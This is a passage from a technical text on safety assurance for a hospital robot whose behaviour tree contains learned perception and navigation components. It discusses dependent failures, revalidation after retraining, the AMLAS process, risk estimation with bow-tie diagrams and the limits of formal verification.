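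Two leaves can also fail together because they depend on the same component. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the nearest person and writes it to the blackboard, where both PathClear? and a rule that sets the speed limit read it. If the network crashes while the stored value is 5 metres, PathClear? will always succeed and the speed rule will allow full speed, however close people come. Storing a timestamp with each value would let both leaves reject old values.

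A shared perception network causes the same problem without a crash, and shared surroundings can too. Suppose an engineer adds a second person detector, so that the robot hits someone only if both miss. Each misses 1% of people in ordinary light and 30% in low sun, and a tenth of encounters happen in low sun. If the detectors err independently within each kind of light, both miss 0.01% of people in ordinary light and 9% in low sun, or 0.9% on average. This is six times the 0.15% found by multiplying their average miss rates, which are 3.9% each. The joint rate could be higher still if both detectors are built on one image network, because they may then miss nearly all the same people.

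Engineers look for such links with dependent failure analysis. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a study that included this analysis for drones that inspect underground mines. A drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path and land by itself, which is useful only if whatever cut the signal did not also damage its navigation equipment.

### A retrained leaf with the same interface

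The developers install a new Navigate! that has learned to take shorter routes. It obeys the same speed limit, returns the same statuses and passes all the old driving tests, but it cuts corners more closely. A nurse walks around a corner and first comes into view 1.2 metres away, rather than 2.5 metres away as she would have with the old version. PathClear? detects her at once and Backup! brakes correctly, but according to the calculation the robot needs 1.75 metres.

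The tree, PathClear? and Backup! are unchanged, but the claim about people coming into view is no longer supported, because its evidence came from trial drives with the old network. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) makes the general point that changes to a learned component can invalidate a previously accepted assurance case.

### Ten leaves that each fail 1% of the time

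Suppose a task needs ten learned leaves in a Sequence, and each fails in at most 1% of runs. The union bound adds these rates, so one or more leaves fail in at most 10 × 1% = 10% of runs, and the task succeeds in at least 90%. This holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the minimum success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%.

Assuming independence therefore makes little difference for a Sequence, although it changed the result sixfold for the two person detectors. The 90.4% does not depend on that assumption if engineers measure each leaf's success rate only in runs where all the earlier leaves have succeeded, because the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that the whole Sequence succeeds.

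Both figures hold only if each failure rate is measured from the states the preceding leaves produce. Suppose the sixth leaf lifts a cup, and its 1% failure rate comes from tests with the cup in the middle of the table. In the real task, the fifth leaf leaves the cup at the edge in 20% of runs, and from there the sixth leaf fails half the time. Its failure rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, and the success rate for the whole task falls to about 81%. Training studies have found larger effects, for example when a faster approach to a box ruined the push that followed. The rates must also count real failures rather than Failure statuses, because a leaf that always returns Success can still fail.

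Testing each leaf separately can take many more runs than testing the whole task. Showing with 95% confidence that one leaf fails in at most 1% of runs takes 299 runs without a failure. Showing this for all ten leaves jointly, at the same confidence, takes 528 failure-free runs per leaf, or 5,280 in total. Running the complete task 29 times without a failure supports the claim that it succeeds at least 90% of the time equally well. Separate tests show which leaf is weakest, and their results can be reused when many tasks share a leaf. But a leaf's failure rate carries over to a new task only if the leaves that run before it produce similar world states.

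### What to check again after replacing a leaf

The robot's safety case shows how much evidence survives a replacement:

| Evidence | After a new Navigate! | After a new PathClear? |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking of the tree | Keep | Keep |
| Speed limiter and braking tests | Keep | Keep |
| Time until braking starts | Repeat if the networks share a processor | Repeat |
| Trial drives to see when people come into view | Repeat | Keep |
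| Miss rate of PathClear? | Repeat with images from the new drives | Repeat |
| Monitor's detection and false-alarm rates | Repeat | Repeat if the monitor reads the network's internal values |

The model-checking result still holds if the model allowed both networks to return any status at any time, or if the new network meets the same assumptions as the old one.

Modular structure therefore supports modular assurance when something outside the network enforces the claim. It helps much less when the claim depends on which situations the robot encounters, because every leaf that moves the robot affects those situations. For example, PathClear? needs new tests after a change to Navigate!, even though no line in the diagram connects them.

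*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a way to record these dependencies. Each component has its own case, which lists what it guarantees and what it requires of the others. A requirement that no component can meet becomes a restriction on use. For example, PathClear? might require Navigate! to stay at least a metre from blind corners. A check on the map could enforce this, and the new Navigate! would then need far fewer trial drives.

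### AMLAS for a single learned part

The process that Hawkins and colleagues propose, AMLAS, has six stages, each of which ends with a written piece of the safety argument. For PathClear?, they might look like this:

| Stage | Result for PathClear? |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Detect people ahead early enough for the robot to stop |
| Safety requirements | Miss at most one person in 1,000 and answer within 0.2 seconds |
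| Data | Images from every corridor and time of day, including children and wheelchair users |
| Learning | A trained network, with records of design choices and internal tests |
| Verification | Results on data kept apart from development |
| Deployment | Tests on the robot, and monitoring of assumptions such as good light |

The deployment stage also requires a log of the errors that engineers expect from the network. The system has to detect the dangerous ones and respond acceptably. A behaviour tree suits this requirement because an engineer can point to the branch that handles each error.

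AMLAS is demanding to apply. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, reports 34 items of safety evidence for that one component. AMLAS also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the safety case for the whole system to justify them, so it covers only a learned leaf of a behaviour tree.

AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, like PathClear?. A leaf trained by reinforcement learning, like Navigate!, has no fixed set of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and verification by an independent team. A simulator used for training has to meet AMLAS's standards for data, such as accuracy and coverage of the real environment.

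Their example is a simulated vehicle with three requirements. It must have at least a 60% probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 10% probability of collision. A collision in one mission out of ten would be unacceptable in a hospital, so the numbers only illustrate the method. Their more useful observation is that the network's requirements are identical to the vehicle's because the network controls the vehicle completely, and that the overlap depends on how much control the network has. This is a good argument for a tree, where the speed limiter and Backup! take over some of the requirements that Navigate! would otherwise have to meet.

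### Combining evidence and updating risk

DARPA's *ANSR* (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) is a US defence research programme on systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning. DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it withstands disturbances and attacks, behaves predictably with respect to a specification, and has an assurance framework that combines different kinds of evidence. DARPA warns that frequent switches to a backup keep the system safe but can prevent it from completing its mission. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*, Vanderbilt University is one of four organisations working on the assurance framework.

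*Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a DARPA-sponsored project at Vanderbilt University, aims to compose probabilistic assurance arguments during design and then use them to manage risk while the system runs. It is intended for surveillance and reconnaissance. According to the project description, the expected advantages of neuro-symbolic systems "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". A related Vanderbilt project is building a testing framework and a small drone to look for weaknesses before deployment.

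*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from Vanderbilt, shows how risk estimates can be updated. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which trace the path from a threat to an accident and mark the barriers along it. The accident rate is the rate of the threat multiplied by the chance that each barrier fails. For the hospital robot, the threat is a person coming within two metres, which happens 200 times a day. If PathClear? misses 0.1% of them and the laser scanner misses 1%, the robot fails to stop for someone 0.002 times a day, or about once in 500 days. When a monitor detects low sun, in which PathClear? misses 3%, the estimate rises to about once in 17 days. If that exceeds the agreed limit, the corresponding claim in the safety case no longer holds, and the robot slows down or parks.

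Hartsell and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with a camera-based network and a radar-based emergency brake. They report a strong correlation between estimated risk and actual collisions, and the calculation added only 0.3 milliseconds to the time the monitors took. The method assumes that the barriers share no failure modes. Its failure rates depend on current conditions, so it can account for low sun if someone has measured each barrier in low sun, but it can't account for two barriers failing together because they run the same network. The group also notes that collisions were common in its prototype. In a mature product, they would be so rare that random simulations might never produce one, leaving no data to estimate the rates.

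The agenda that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026 covers systems that contain foundation models. It asks for four things:

- Each learned component has a written contract that states its assumptions, its expected outputs and how it reports uncertainty.
- Tests look for violations of the system's requirements, and their results help to set the thresholds for runtime monitors.
- Formal verification concentrates on the contracts, the interfaces and the small parts that engineers can specify exactly.
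- A verified safe controller takes over when the assumptions behind the learned one stop holding.

After an update, engineers would then have to renew only the evidence that depends on the changed contract. The agenda proposes research and reports no experiment showing that this works. It also warns against merging proofs, test statistics and field records into a single confidence score. The same concern limits the use of a risk estimate like ReSonAte's. A hospital needs a number like "once in 500 days" to make its decision, but the estimate would look the same whether the laser scanner's 1% came from thousands of trials or from a guess.

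### Formal reasoning about the wrong world

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case for symbolic structure in *NeuroStrata*. They argue that replacing uncertain layers with interpretable symbolic ones makes decisions deterministic, so engineers can apply established methods of testing and proof.

A sceptic can answer that determinism does not help if the symbols are wrong. If PathClear? misses the person in the dark coat, the tree will make the same wrong decision every time, and the model checker will confirm that it follows its rules. The structure may even make matters worse by inspiring confidence. Evidence for seven of the eight claims in the robot's safety case looks reassuring, but the whole argument could still fail because of the eighth. Someone who reads "PathClear?" in a diagram may also easily mistake a guess about an image for a fact about the corridor.

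The 2026 agenda accepts most of this. In its example, the system's model of the scene omits a pedestrian, so all later reasoning can be formally correct and still wrong about the world. Zheng and colleagues reply that an explicit boundary between network and symbols gives engineers a place to state assumptions, attach uncertainty, run tests and install monitors. A monolithic policy can also miss the pedestrian, but it has no separate PathClear? condition whose miss rate its designers could measure.

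The reply is sound, but it depends on someone measuring the error rates of the learned Conditions. Without those measurements, a tree looks like a checkable design but has little of the benefit. Engineers could easily print each learned Condition's latest miss rate, with its date and test site, next to the node in the diagram. They could also name the node after what the network reports, so that PathClear? becomes NoPersonDetected?.
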